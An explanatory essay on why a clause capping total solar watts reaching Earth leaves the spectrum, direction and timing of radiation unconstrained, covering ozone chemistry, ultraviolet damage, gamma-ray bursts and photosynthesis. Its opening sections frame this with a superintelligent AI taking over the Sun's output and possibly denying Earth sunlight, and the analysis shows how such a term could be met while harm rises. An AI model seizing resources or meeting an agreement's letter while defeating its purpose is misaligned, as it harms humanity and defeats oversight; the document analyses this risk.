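# Total energy budgets and the spectrum, timing and direction of radiation reaching Earth

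## What a limit on total watts fixes and what it leaves open

Almost all the energy that drives Earth's weather, oceans and living things arrives as radiation from the Sun. The total solar irradiance is the power, over all wavelengths, that falls on one square metre facing the Sun at Earth's mean distance. It is about 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²). This figure does not include the radiation's spectrum, which runs from ultraviolet through visible light to infrared, the part of the sky it comes from, or the hours and seasons when it reaches a given place. The Sun supplies all of these together, so nobody has had to ask for any of them separately.

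This question comes from a debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Such an AI might surround the Sun with collectors and take its whole output. In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, asked whether it would leave an opening for sunlight to reach Earth, and answered that it would not unless it cared about something there. He and Nate Soares make the argument again in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so the AI would lose very little by letting that light through, but in their view it would still need a reason to do so. People could easily spare enough sugar to feed the nearest anthill, but hardly anyone does. Yudkowsky also doesn't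 expect trade to save the sunlight, since the AI could probably get whatever humanity offers elsewhere with fewer resources.

Others think it matters a good deal that an AI would give up so little by preserving Earth. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post that calls its own numbers speculative, estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. A very slight concern for people might then be enough, whether the AI has it or another powerful party compensates the AI for preserving Earth. The post gives roughly a 70 percent chance that such slight motives exist and are enough to keep people alive while the AI's industry expands. One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for Earth would take the galaxy. The author replied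 that slight concern here means being willing to give up that share. The two sides thus largely agree on how much an AI would give up, and differ over what kind of caring it would have. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, hold that it would have to care "in precisely the right way", which they think unlikely. Even the more hopeful post allows that an AI with very slight concern might keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans.

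Even if an AI were willing to promise Earth its sunlight, someone would have to decide what the promise should contain. No published proposal for an agreement with an AI appears to include a clause on radiation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft agreement, but its parties are states and its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence too early. In an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) asks them not to endanger "the ecological conditions on Earth that allow humanity to survive", but does not specify what those conditions are in physical terms. Someone drafting a physical term from scratch would probably begin with the simplest one, a fixed number of watts.

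### The basic quantities

The International Astronomical Union, in *IAU 2015 Resolution B2 on Recommended Zero Points* (2015), gives the total solar irradiance as 1,361 ± 1 W/m². It also sets the Sun's nominal output in all directions at 3.828 × 10²⁶ W.

The power Earth intercepts equals the irradiance times the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. With a radius of 6,371 km, the disc covers about 1.275 × 10¹⁴ m², so Earth intercepts about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W, or 174 petawatts, the same value given by UCAR, the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research. This is one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's total output.

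Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the 1,361 W/m² reaching that disc averages about 340 W/m² over the entire globe, day and night, as NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight* explains. Hardly any place receives that amount steadily. At the equinoxes, the middle latitudes get roughly 70 percent as much as the equator, and the polar circles about 40 percent.

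The total solar irradiance varies naturally by about 0.08 percent, or 1 W/m², according to *Nominal values for selected solar and planetary quantities* (2016). Over the whole planet, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W, some seven times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Earth's slightly oval orbit has a much larger effect. Sunlight is nearly 7 percent stronger in early January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, than in early July. A clause that sets a single figure would therefore need a tolerance and an averaging period. A tolerance wide enough for the Sun's own variation would allow changes of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W, and a yearly average would not set a limit for any particular day.

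### One number against a function

Physicists describe radiation with the radiance $L(\lambda, \Omega, x, t)$, a function of wavelength $\lambda$, the direction $\Omega$ from which the radiation comes, place $x$ and time $t$. Radiance is power per unit area, per unit of solid angle (a patch of sky) and per unit of wavelength. Its values at every point on top of the atmosphere describe everything about the incoming radiation that matters here, leaving aside finer properties such as polarisation.

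The total budget, an agreed figure for the sum of all radiation reaching Earth, is what remains after adding up $L$ over everything except time:

$$P(t)=\int_{\text{globe}}\int_{\text{sky}}\int_{0}^{\infty} L(\lambda,\Omega,x,t)\,\cos\theta\;d\lambda\,d\Omega\,dA$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the incoming ray and the vertical, and its cosine accounts for a slanting beam spreading over more ground. For ordinary sunlight the formula gives 1,361 W/m² times the area of the disc, as it should. If the agreement counts watts as a yearly average, we also integrate over $t$, which removes the dependence on time too.

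A rough count shows how much detail the integral discards. Dividing the spectrum into 100 bands, the sky into 100 patches, the globe into 1,000 regions and the day into 24 hours gives 240 million cells, each of which can hold a different amount of power. A daily budget is one equation in 240 million unknowns, so 239,999,999 of them remain free. Finer divisions raise the number without limit. The only other constraint is that power cannot be negative, so any cell can hold anything from zero to the entire budget.

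If a pattern of radiation meets the budget, it will still meet it after any number of transfers of watts from one cell to another. An inspector who measured only $P$ could not detect these transfers.

### Response curves and the worst case

This matters because the effect of a watt depends on its wavelength, its direction and the time of day it arrives. How much it varies depends on the effect in question. The response curve $R$ gives the amount of a given effect that one watt produces in each cell. When the effect is biological, such as sunburn, and the curve runs over wavelength, biologists call it an action spectrum. For effects at the ground, a curve that starts from the top of the atmosphere has to include how much radiation the air transmits, and especially how much the ozone layer absorbs.

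The effect $E$ is the sum of the radiation, cell by cell, with each cell weighted by its response. In shorthand, with $dP$ for the power in a small cell:

$$E=\int R\,dP \;\le\; R_{\max}\int dP \;=\; R_{\max}\,P$$

The inequality holds because no cell has a response above the peak, $R_{\max}$, and it becomes an equality only when every watt is at the peak. So with the total fixed, the worst case for a harmful effect puts all the free watts where the response curve is highest. For a beneficial effect, such as plant growth, the worst case puts them where the curve is lowest, where the response may be zero.

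Usually only part of the power would be free to move. Let $f$ be the free share, taken evenly from the existing radiation, and let $\bar R$ be the average response of that radiation. The effect can then grow by a factor of

$$1+f\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\bar R}-1\right)$$

How much an effect can change when total watts are fixed depends mostly on the ratio of peak to average response. If the peak is 1,000 times the average, moving 0.08 percent of the watts to the peak raises the effect by about 80 percent. That fraction of the watts is no larger than the Sun's natural variation in total output.

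As an invented example, suppose a total of 1,000 W is split between two bands. Each watt in band A does 1 unit of damage and supports 1 unit of plant growth, while each watt in band B does 100 units of damage and supports no growth.

| Arrangement | Band A (W) | Band B (W) | Total (W) | Damage | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,990 | 990 |
| 20 W shifted from A to B | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,970 | 970 |
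| Everything in B | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Everything in A | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,000 W in every row. Shifting 2 percent of that power doubles the damage but reduces growth by only 2 percent, so someone watching the crops would notice little. In the extreme case, damage rises fiftyfold and growth stops.

Adding a second clause that fixes the damage at 1,990 units works when there are only two bands, because two equations determine two unknowns. It fails when there is a third. Suppose band C does 50.5 units of damage per watt, and 5 W from A and 5 W from B are moved into C. The total is still 985 + 5 + 10 = 1,000 W, and the damage is still 985 + 500 + 505 = 1,990 units. Both clauses hold, yet 1 percent of the radiation now lies in a band that was empty before, where it may have other effects. Each added clause fixes only the effect it names, so an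 effect with a different curve can still change.

The formula assumes that doubling the watts in a cell doubles their effect, and that one cell does not alter the response of another. Real effects often violate these assumptions. Some appear only above a threshold, and ultraviolet can change the ozone layer and with it the response curve for everything underneath. If an effect grows with the square of the intensity, delivering the same energy at twice the intensity in half the time doubles the effect without changing the average power or the spectrum. In such cases the simple worst case may understate what a rearrangement could do.

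### What could change the radiation

Different kinds of structure could redistribute the watts across different variables of $L$. A sunshade between Earth and the Sun reduces the power reaching Earth, and one made of filtering material could reduce it at chosen wavelengths. Orbiting mirrors roughly preserve the Sun's spectrum but send light to places when they would otherwise be dark. A beam can concentrate power in one wavelength, one direction and one small area, so it is the closest practical equivalent to the worst case above. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, mentions speculation that large solar collectors might power directed-energy weapons.

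The collectors would probably form a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate bodies orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson first wrote in 1960 of a "spherical shell", but *The Search for Technosignatures* recounts that he soon explained that he meant a swarm, knowing that a solid sphere would be very unstable. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) estimates that harnessing about 1 percent of the Sun's power would need 0.7 percent of Mercury's mass, as foil half a millimetre thick. Building a swarm of that size might take only decades if each batch of collectors powered the manufacture of the next, but nobody has run this kind of self-expanding manufacturing in space.

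*Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) covers the case where such a swarm consists of many small collectors in random orbits that sometimes shade one another. The collectors block a share $1-e^{-\tau}$ of the starlight, where $\tau$ is their combined cross-section divided by the area of a sphere at their distance from the star. If $\tau$ is 0.01, they block 1 percent, and Earth would lose about 14 W/m² of direct sunlight, more than ten times the Sun's natural variation. If $\tau$ is 1, the collectors have enough area to cover the sphere once, but they block only 63 percent of the light because they overlap.

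Collectors block sunlight, but they also give off waste heat. In a steady state, a closed shell inside Earth's orbit that stores little energy and sends little away in beams must radiate as much power as it absorbs. If it radiates evenly in all directions, conservation of energy keeps the flux at Earth's distance at 1,361 W/m². At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the shell's outer face would settle near 630 K (about 360 °C) and emit infrared, most strongly at a wavelength of about 4.6 micrometres, so Earth would receive the same total power as before but no daylight.

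An opening in the shell for Earth restores daylight, but heat from the rest of the shell still arrives, bringing the total to about 2,700 W/m², twice the normal amount. If Earth absorbed the same share of this heat as it does of sunlight, the temperature at which it radiates to space would have to rise from about 255 K to about 303 K. This fits the warning in *If Anyone Builds It* that infrared from the collectors would cook Earth unless someone aimed it carefully. A limit on total watts helps here because it forbids the doubling.

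Collectors beyond Earth's orbit would not block direct sunlight, but they would send some heat back inward. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) finds that only a sphere outside Earth's orbit could let life on Earth persist and keep solar cells cool enough to work. His partial version, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine, a solar industry publication. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K. A limit on total watts would count the returning heat. Peters concludes that a planet inside such a structure would need some form of temperature control. If a sunshade blocked as many watts of sunlight as the collectors sent back in heat, the total would return to its agreed value, but with less sunlight and more infrared.

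## Ultraviolet, ionising radiation and the ozone layer

If a sunshade blocked half a percent of the sunlight reaching Earth and mirrors replaced it with extra red light, the total would stay at 1,361 W/m². Nobody would see the difference without instruments if the missing light came from the green part of the spectrum, but if it came from the shortest ultraviolet wavelengths, Earth would lose the light that produces its ozone layer.

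Ultraviolet is divided into three bands: UV-A (315–400 nanometres, nm), the mildest; UV-B (280–315 nm), which burns skin; and UV-C (100–280 nm), which readily breaks DNA. Kozakis and Kaltenegger (2019) use present-day Earth as the baseline for their study of planets around ageing stars, *Atmospheres and UV Environments of Earth-like Planets Throughout Post-Main Sequence Evolution*. By their figures, 18.9 W/m² of UV-B and 7.1 W/m² of UV-C reach the top of the atmosphere, or 1.4 percent and 0.5 percent of the total incoming radiation. At the ground, 2.2 W/m² of UV-B remains, along with about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ W/m² of UV-C, or roughly one photon per square metre every two seconds.

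### How ultraviolet makes and destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, O₃. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 50 km up. The physicist Sydney Chapman worked out the basic cycle in 1930, and Kozakis, Mendonça and Buchhave (2022), in *Is ozone a reliable proxy for molecular oxygen?*, go through it in detail:

1. Light at 175–242 nm splits an ordinary oxygen molecule into two atoms: O₂ → O + O.
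2. Each atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone: O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M. M is any nearby molecule that carries off the spare energy. This reaction runs faster in dense, cold air.
3. Longer ultraviolet, and even some visible light, splits the ozone again: O₃ → O₂ + O. The loose atom usually finds another oxygen molecule and makes new ozone, so this step alone destroys very little.
4. Now and then a loose atom meets an ozone molecule instead, and both turn back into ordinary oxygen: O₃ + O → 2 O₂. This is a real loss, because only light below 242 nm can start the cycle again.

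These four reactions alone would give Earth about twice the ozone it has, according to Rugheimer, Kaltenegger and colleagues (2012), in *Spectral Fingerprints of Earth-like Planets Around FGK Stars*. Catalysts account for the difference. The most important is nitric oxide, NO:

$$\mathrm{NO + O_3 \rightarrow NO_2 + O_2}$$
$$\mathrm{NO_2 + O \rightarrow NO + O_2}$$

The net result is the same as in step 4, but the nitric oxide comes out unchanged and can react again. One molecule can therefore destroy many ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a less reactive compound. The hydroxyl radical, OH, works similarly, as do chlorine and bromine, much of which comes from industrial chemicals.

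Longer ultraviolet also helps make these catalysts. When light below about 310 nm splits ozone, it releases an oxygen atom with extra energy. That atom can turn water vapour into OH, or nitrous oxide (N₂O, which soil bacteria give off) into nitric oxide.

Short ultraviolet builds ozone while longer ultraviolet mostly helps destroy it, and the balance between production and loss depends heavily on the ratio of the two. Kozakis and colleagues compare the power below 200 nm with the power at 200–400 nm, a ratio of 0.0010 for the Sun. In standard solar spectra, only about 2 W/m², or 0.14 percent of the total, lies below 242 nm. The Sun's output at these wavelengths also varies far more over its eleven-year cycle than its total output does.

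Ozone absorbs most strongly at 200–300 nm. It stops practically all UV-C and most UV-B, but lets about 80 percent of UV-A reach the ground. Removing UV-C can increase the UV-B that people receive, because the ozone layer thins without UV-C and more UV-B reaches the ground.

### Model planets under different ultraviolet

Astronomers have modelled Earth-like planets around many kinds of stars. They usually place each planet where it receives the same total power as Earth, to isolate the effect of the spectrum.

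Rugheimer and colleagues went furthest in separating the effects of ultraviolet from those of other wavelengths. They combined the visible and infrared spectrum of a 6,000 K star, slightly hotter than the Sun, with the measured ultraviolet of stars at 7,000, 6,000 and 4,500 K, and ran a model of Earth's atmosphere to a steady state under each combination. More ultraviolet reduced methane and nitrous oxide and produced more ozone, which warmed the upper stratosphere by absorbing light. When they instead kept the ultraviolet the same and changed the visible light, ozone responded only weakly.

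For complete stars, where both parts of the spectrum change, the ozone column (the number of ozone molecules above each square centimetre) rises from 2.6 × 10¹⁸ under a star at 4,500 K to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ under one at 7,000 K. Under the Sun it is 5.3 × 10¹⁸. The coolest star, at 4,250 K, is an exception, with 3.5 × 10¹⁸. It is young and active, and emits nearly twice as much ultraviolet as the next-coolest star in the series.

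Kozakis and Kaltenegger's model planets around two red giants, Pollux and β Ceti, show the effect of UV-C more directly. The planet around Pollux receives slightly less UV-B than the one around β Ceti (3.1 against 3.2 W/m²) and about a third less UV-C (0.62 against 0.90 W/m²). Its ozone column is a quarter thinner, and 0.69 W/m² of UV-B reaches its surface, 17 percent more than the 0.59 W/m² on the planet around β Ceti.

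The risk of sunburn is lower on a planet that receives little UV-B and little UV-C than on one that receives full-strength UV-B and no UV-C. On a planet orbiting γ Crucis, the coolest giant in the study, the ozone column would be only 12 percent as thick as Earth's. About 46 percent of the incoming UV-B would get through, four times the share on Earth, but so little would arrive that the ground would receive only 0.0025 W/m².

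Kozakis and colleagues ran a larger set of models in 2022, covering five stars and oxygen levels from 0.01 to 150 percent of today's. The table gives their results at today's oxygen level. The ozone columns come from curves they fitted to their model runs.

| Star | UV-C in (W/m²) | UV-B in (W/m²) | Short-to-long ratio | Ozone column (10¹⁸ per cm²) | UV-B at ground (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
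| 6,000 K | 11.2 | 22.4 | 0.0028 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Sun | 6.7 | 16.2 | 0.0010 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 K | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.0010 | 4.3 | 0.68 |
| 4,500 K | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.0012 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 K | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.0084 | 4.3 | 0.0065 |

In the first two rows, the hotter star sends in 38 percent more UV-B than the Sun, yet slightly less reaches the ground because its UV-C is 67 percent stronger and builds a thicker ozone layer. Further down the table, UV-C falls to a four-hundredth of its highest value while the ozone column shrinks by only about 40 percent, because the cool stars emit little of the shorter-wavelength ultraviolet that makes ozone but even less of the longer-wavelength ultraviolet that helps destroy it. An agreement that limited only incoming UV-B would not account for this, since the same incoming UV-B can give quite different amounts at the surface.

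Ozone also depends on other gases in the air. In the second part of the series, *Is ozone a reliable proxy for molecular oxygen?*, Kozakis, Mendonça and colleagues (2025) repeated the runs with ten times and one-tenth of today's nitrous oxide. At today's oxygen level, the tenfold increase left the planet of the 5,000 K star with 47 percent of its ozone. The planet of the 3,000 K star kept 95 percent, because that star emits too little ultraviolet to turn much nitrous oxide into nitric oxide. Under the 6,000 K star, the same increase raised surface UV-B by a factor of 1.8. With a tenth of the nitrous oxide, ozone under the Sun rose by 29 percent. Farming adds nitrous oxide to Earth's air every year, so the effect of the Sun's ultraviolet would change over time even if its spectrum stayed the same.

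All these studies use one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. The Sun is fixed at 60° from overhead, and there are no seasons, winds or differences between the equator and the poles. The 2022 models have cloudless skies and leave out industrial chlorine and bromine. They also solve for a final steady state, so they do not show how long a change would take.

They don't quite reproduce Earth either. Kozakis and Kaltenegger's ozone column for present-day Earth is 5.4 × 10¹⁸ molecules per square centimetre, or about 200 Dobson units (one unit is 2.69 × 10¹⁶), while the real average is close to 300. Their 2.2 W/m² of UV-B at the ground is therefore probably too high for a Sun at that angle. The 2022 study has 1.6 W/m². The comparisons between stars are more reliable than the individual values, and the direction of the UV-C effect follows from well-established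 chemistry.

### Two swaps that keep the total the same

The first swap replaces all UV-C, about 7 W/m², with red light. Ozone production from oxygen would stop. Ozone loss would slow, since UV-C also splits ozone, but it would continue under UV-B and visible light. Ozone would decline quickly in the upper stratosphere, where it turns over within days or weeks, but might last for years lower down. Some would remain near the ground, where nitrogen dioxide and longer-wavelength light produce it in smog. Nobody appears to have modelled this exact case, and none of the stars above matches it, because their short and long ultraviolet weaken together.

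The second swap moves 0.5 percent of the total, 6.8 W/m², from the near infrared into UV-B. Incoming UV-B rises by 36 percent, from 18.9 to 25.7 W/m². If the added light has the same mix of wavelengths as natural UV-B, the amount at the ground also rises by 36 percent, from 2.2 to about 3.0 W/m². The 6,000 K star added a similar amount of UV-B without raising the amount at the ground, because it also added UV-C, which thickened the ozone layer. This swap adds no UV-C, so the layer does not thicken. The extra UV-B would split more ozone and produce more of the catalysts that destroy it, which would probably thin the layer somewhat.

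The total power of UV-B is a poor guide to harm, because shorter wavelengths do far more damage than longer ones. In the International Commission on Illumination's standard action spectrum for sunburn, all wavelengths from 250 to 298 nm count equally, and the effect then falls tenfold for roughly every 11 nm up to 328 nm. A watt at 298 nm burns skin as much as 40 watts at 315 nm. The curve for DNA damage that Richard Setlow published in 1974 is steeper. On that curve, a watt at 300 nm does about 30 times the damage of a watt at 310 nm.

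Thomas, Melott and colleagues, in *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth*, combine such a curve with the absorption by ozone. In simplified form, the dose rate at the ground is

$$D=\int A(\lambda)\,I_0(\lambda)\,e^{-\sigma(\lambda)N/\cos\theta}\,d\lambda$$

Here $A$ is the action spectrum, $I_0$ the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, $\sigma$ the strength of ozone's absorption, $N$ the ozone column and $\theta$ the Sun's angle from overhead. The exponential makes the shortest UV-B wavelengths very sensitive to ozone. At 295 nm a normal layer lets through less than a thousandth of the light, so a thinner layer increases that light many times over.

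The table applies this formula to both swaps, using standard solar and ozone data, with the Sun 30° from overhead and an initial 300 Dobson units of ozone. This rough calculation ignores scattering. It assumes that a tenth of the ozone survives the first swap, roughly the share that lies below the stratosphere today, and that the second swap leaves the ozone unchanged. All values are multiples of today's level.

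| Case | UV-B watts at ground | Sunburn | DNA damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% of the total into UV-B, natural mix | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% of the total into UV-B, all at 305 nm | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Half the ozone gone, sunlight unchanged | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Red light instead of UV-C, a tenth of the ozone left | 4 | 12 | 70 |

The fourfold rise in UV-B in the last row agrees with the result for the red giant γ Crucis, where a similarly thin ozone layer let through four times the usual share. The second and third rows have the same power in the same band, but their DNA damage differs by almost half. Light at 305 nm has a wavelength short enough to damage DNA and long enough to get through the ozone. A limit on total UV-B would allow the UV-B to be concentrated at this wavelength, just as a limit on total watts allows the swap.

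A version of the first swap that changed fewer watts would do more damage. Removing only the light below 242 nm, about 2 W/m², would stop ozone production but leave the UV-C at 242–280 nm, which ordinary oxygen does not absorb. Once the ozone layer had shrunk to a few percent of its present thickness, some of this light would reach the ground. As a rough guide, in the 2022 models with a thousandth of today's oxygen and much less ozone, 0.015 W/m² of the Sun's UV-C reached the surface.

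The sunburn column shows how much faster people would burn. Someone who now burns after half an hour would burn in about 18 minutes with the extra light at 305 nm, and in two and a half minutes if only a tenth of the ozone remained. UV-B also causes skin cancer and damages the eyes. People can protect themselves with clothing and shade, but most other living things cannot.

Plankton are probably a bigger concern, because they feed most of the life in the sea. *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst* (Thomas, Jackman and colleagues, 2005) cites work reporting that UV-B increases of only 10–30 percent could kill many organisms, especially phytoplankton, the tiny floating plants. By that standard even the milder swap would be dangerous. But the threshold is old and a poor guide to effects on whole populations, since water absorbs ultraviolet and many cells can repair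 their DNA. In field experiments, moderately higher UV-B has mostly reduced crop growth only slightly, partly because leaves make pigments that absorb it, but those results cannot be extrapolated to a seventyfold rise in DNA damage.

The DNA figures also depend on the choice of curve. *Biosignatures from Earth-Like Planets Around M Dwarfs*, another modelling study, uses a different curve and treats its doses as illustrative only, because the response varies with the kind of DNA damage and with conditions around the cell. The factor of 70 could easily be 40 or 150. Any curve that rises steeply towards short wavelengths, as the known ones for DNA do, would still give a large increase.

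### X-rays and gamma rays

Much smaller amounts of energy can damage the ozone layer if they arrive as X-rays or gamma rays. These don't reach the ground in any quantity. They stop in the upper air, where they break up nitrogen molecules, and the loose nitrogen atoms react with oxygen:

$$\mathrm{N + O_2 \rightarrow NO + O}$$

The nitric oxide then destroys ozone in the catalytic cycle above. Most of the harm at the surface comes later, when ordinary sunlight passes through the thinned ozone layer.

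The best-studied case is a gamma-ray burst, a brief and extremely bright flash from an exploding or merging star. Thomas, Jackman and colleagues modelled a ten-second burst about 6,500 light years away. They judged that at least one burst had probably hit Earth from within that distance in the past billion years. The modelled burst has a fluence, or energy per unit area over the whole pulse, of 100 kJ/m² at Earth. Sunlight delivers that much to a surface facing the Sun in 73 seconds, and more than 400,000 times as much in a year.

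They used a two-dimensional model from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 18 latitude bands and 58 altitude levels. It simulated the chemistry second by second for a week and then day by day for 20 years. In the simulation, the burst destroyed about 35 percent of the world's ozone, and up to 55 percent at some latitudes. A loss of at least 10 percent lasted for more than five years. They estimated that UV-B at the ground would be about three times normal where half the ozone is gone. This is higher than the factor of 1.8 in the table above, which is for a high Sun. The factor grows when the Sun is lower and its light passes through more ozone.

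The burst would destroy a third of the ozone with little energy because the nitrogen oxides and related compounds it produces are catalysts, so each molecule acts repeatedly. In the longer paper, Thomas and colleagues assume that every 35 electronvolts of absorbed energy produces one pair of ions, and that each pair leads to 1.25 molecules of these compounds. Spread over the whole globe, this would amount to about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ molecules above each square centimetre, or one for every 14 molecules of ozone.

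That paper also varied the season, the latitude and the size of the burst. With the same 100 kJ/m², ozone losses in the worst cases reached 38 percent globally and 74 percent locally, and losses of 10 percent or more lasted up to seven years. DNA damage rose to as much as 16 times the normal yearly global average. The largest percentage losses of ozone were often near the poles, but DNA damage was greatest at low and middle latitudes because sunlight is stronger towards the equator. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) gives a similar recovery time for the ozone layer, about a decade.

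Part of the layer repairs itself sooner. When ozone at 30–40 km disappears, short-wavelength ultraviolet reaches lower altitudes and makes new ozone below about 20 km. This repair needs wavelengths below 242 nm, so it would fail if the UV-C were also missing. Losing both the ozone and the UV-C would therefore do more lasting harm than losing either alone.

A cap on total watts gives almost no protection here. A burst that delivers 100 kJ/m² adds only about 3 milliwatts per square metre to the yearly average. If the agreement allows that average to vary by 1 W/m², as the Sun's variation would require, about 300 such bursts a year would fit within the tolerance. A cap that applied every second would prohibit the ten-second burst, during which gamma rays arrive at 10 kW/m², seven times the power of sunlight, but would still allow the same energy spread evenly over months.

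Thomas and colleagues found little difference in ozone damage between bursts lasting 1 second and 1,000 seconds. *Gamma-Ray Bursts as a Threat to Life on Earth* (2009) reports that, for a given fluence and spectrum, the peak global ozone loss is about the same for durations from fractions of a second to years. The total energy and the hardness of the spectrum, meaning how much of the energy comes as high-energy photons, matter more. Softer X-rays stop far above the ozone layer, while the burst in the 2005 model had its greatest effect at about 30 km, close to the densest ozone. *Terrestrial Consequences of Spectral and Temporal Variability in Ionizing Photon Events* covers spectra that peak anywhere from 1.875 keV, in the X-rays, to 187.5 MeV.

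The nitrogen oxides also darken the sky slightly, because nitrogen dioxide absorbs visible light. Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere would stay at 1,361 W/m², but Melott, Thomas and colleagues calculate in *Climatic and Biogeochemical Effects of a Galactic Gamma-Ray Burst* that nitrogen dioxide could cut sunlight at the ground by up to a few percent, most of all near the poles. They suggest that this might be enough to start a glaciation.

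The burst models call for some caution. They omit the industrial chlorine now in the stratosphere because they were designed to explain ancient extinctions, and their winds do not respond to the temperature changes caused by ozone loss. The link between a burst and the mass extinction at the end of the Ordovician period, about 443 million years ago, is a hypothesis. The ozone loss is better supported, because satellite measurements show that particle storms from the Sun produce nitrogen oxides and destroy ozone in the same way, though on a much smaller scale.

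Research on supernovae, the explosions of whole stars, supports the same conclusion, and estimates of the distance at which they are dangerous have increased. *Distances to Recent Near-Earth Supernovae From Geological and Lunar 60Fe* (2023) reports that the estimated "kill distance", within which a supernova could cause a mass extinction through ozone loss, rose from 8 parsecs in 2003 to 10 in 2015 (a parsec is 3.26 light years). Thomas and Yelland (2023), in *Terrestrial Effects of Nearby Supernovae*, argue for at least 20 parsecs, citing other recent work that found significant effects from a supernova's X-rays out to 50 parsecs. *Sharp Rise in Cosmic Ray Irradiation of Organisms on Earth* (2024) cites Thomas and Yelland for the result that an ordinary supernova at 20 parsecs would destroy at least 40 percent of Earth's ozone.

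The details are less certain than the trend. Thomas and Yelland also corrected earlier models of supernovae at 50 and 100 parsecs, which lowered the estimated ozone loss, especially at the greater distance. Much of the damage in these models comes from cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei and other charged particles, so a budget that counts only electromagnetic radiation leaves them out.

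## Visible light, near infrared and heat radiation at equal watts

Ultraviolet carries about 8 percent of the Sun's power. Visible light, at 400–700 nm, carries about 39 percent, or 530 W/m². The other 53 percent is infrared, nearly all of it near infrared, at 700 nm to 4 micrometres (µm). Almost none is thermal infrared, the heat radiation that bodies near room temperature emit at about 4–50 µm. Moving power from visible light into either kind of infrared would change how much plants grow, how far ice spreads and how warm the ground is, even if the ultraviolet stayed the same.

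### The light that plants use

Plants, algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise much as plants do) use light of roughly 400–700 nm to build sugar from water and carbon dioxide. Plant scientists usually count this light in photons, because chlorophyll absorbs one photon at a time. Photons of longer wavelength carry less energy. According to *Photosynthetic exergy I. Thermodynamic limits for habitable-zone planets* (2026), no known organism that makes oxygen relies mainly on photons beyond about 750 nm. Photons at 1,000 nm only warm the leaf, regardless of how many arrive.

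If 265 W/m², half the power in the photosynthetic band, moved to wavelengths around 1,000 nm, the total would still be 1,361 W/m². People outdoors might not notice, since their eyes adjust to larger changes whenever a cloud passes, but plants would have half as many photons for photosynthesis.

Halving the light would reduce growth by less than half in strong light and by more than half in deep shade. A leaf in strong light already receives more photons than it can process, so losing some of them has little effect. Jin, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Far‐Red Photons Drive Leaf Photosynthesis Less Efficiently Than PAR Light*, measured lettuce leaves under many mixtures of light. On the curve they fitted, halving the light from 400 to 200 micromoles of photons per square metre per second lowers photosynthesis by about 38 percent. (Full sunlight is about 2,000 on this scale.) Greenhouse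 growers have a rule of thumb that 1 percent less light reduces the harvest by 0.5–1 percent, though it was never meant for a cut this large. Shaded plants would lose more because every plant burns some of its sugar just to stay alive, and one that barely makes enough for this today would starve.

Algae and other plankton do about half of the world's photosynthesis. In clear ocean water they can grow down to about 100 m, where 1 percent of the surface light remains. If the light were halved, that limit would be about 85 m. *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life* (2026) points out that nutrients, rather than light, limit much of the growth on Earth. Nutrient-poor seas would therefore probably lose less than half of their production.

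The 700 nm limit for photosynthetic light is partly a convention. The plant physiologist K. J. McCree recommended it in 1972, and Zhen, van Iersel and Bugbee (2021), in *Why Far-Red Photons Should Be Included in the Definition of Photosynthetic Photons*, argue for moving it to 750 nm. Photosynthesis passes electrons through two structures in series, the first most responsive to light near 680 nm and the second to light near 700 nm. Far-red light, at 700–750 nm, drives mostly the second, so it produces very little photosynthesis by itself. Visible light tends to overdrive the first, and adding some far-red restores the balance. In whole stands of 14 plant species, far-red photons worked as well as visible ones until they made up about 30 percent of the total, beyond which extra far-red had no effect. In a separate laser experiment, photons above 752 nm had no effect.

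Jin and colleagues found a smaller benefit from far-red. Adding it to the light on lettuce leaves raised photosynthesis only 39–64 percent as much as adding the same number of red and blue photons, mainly because leaves absorb far-red poorly. In a dense crop, lower leaves can catch some of the far-red that passes through the upper ones, so results from whole stands are probably a better guide to crops in a field. The same lettuces also grew larger when far-red replaced about a fifth of their photons, partly because far-red makes leaves spread out and catch more light.

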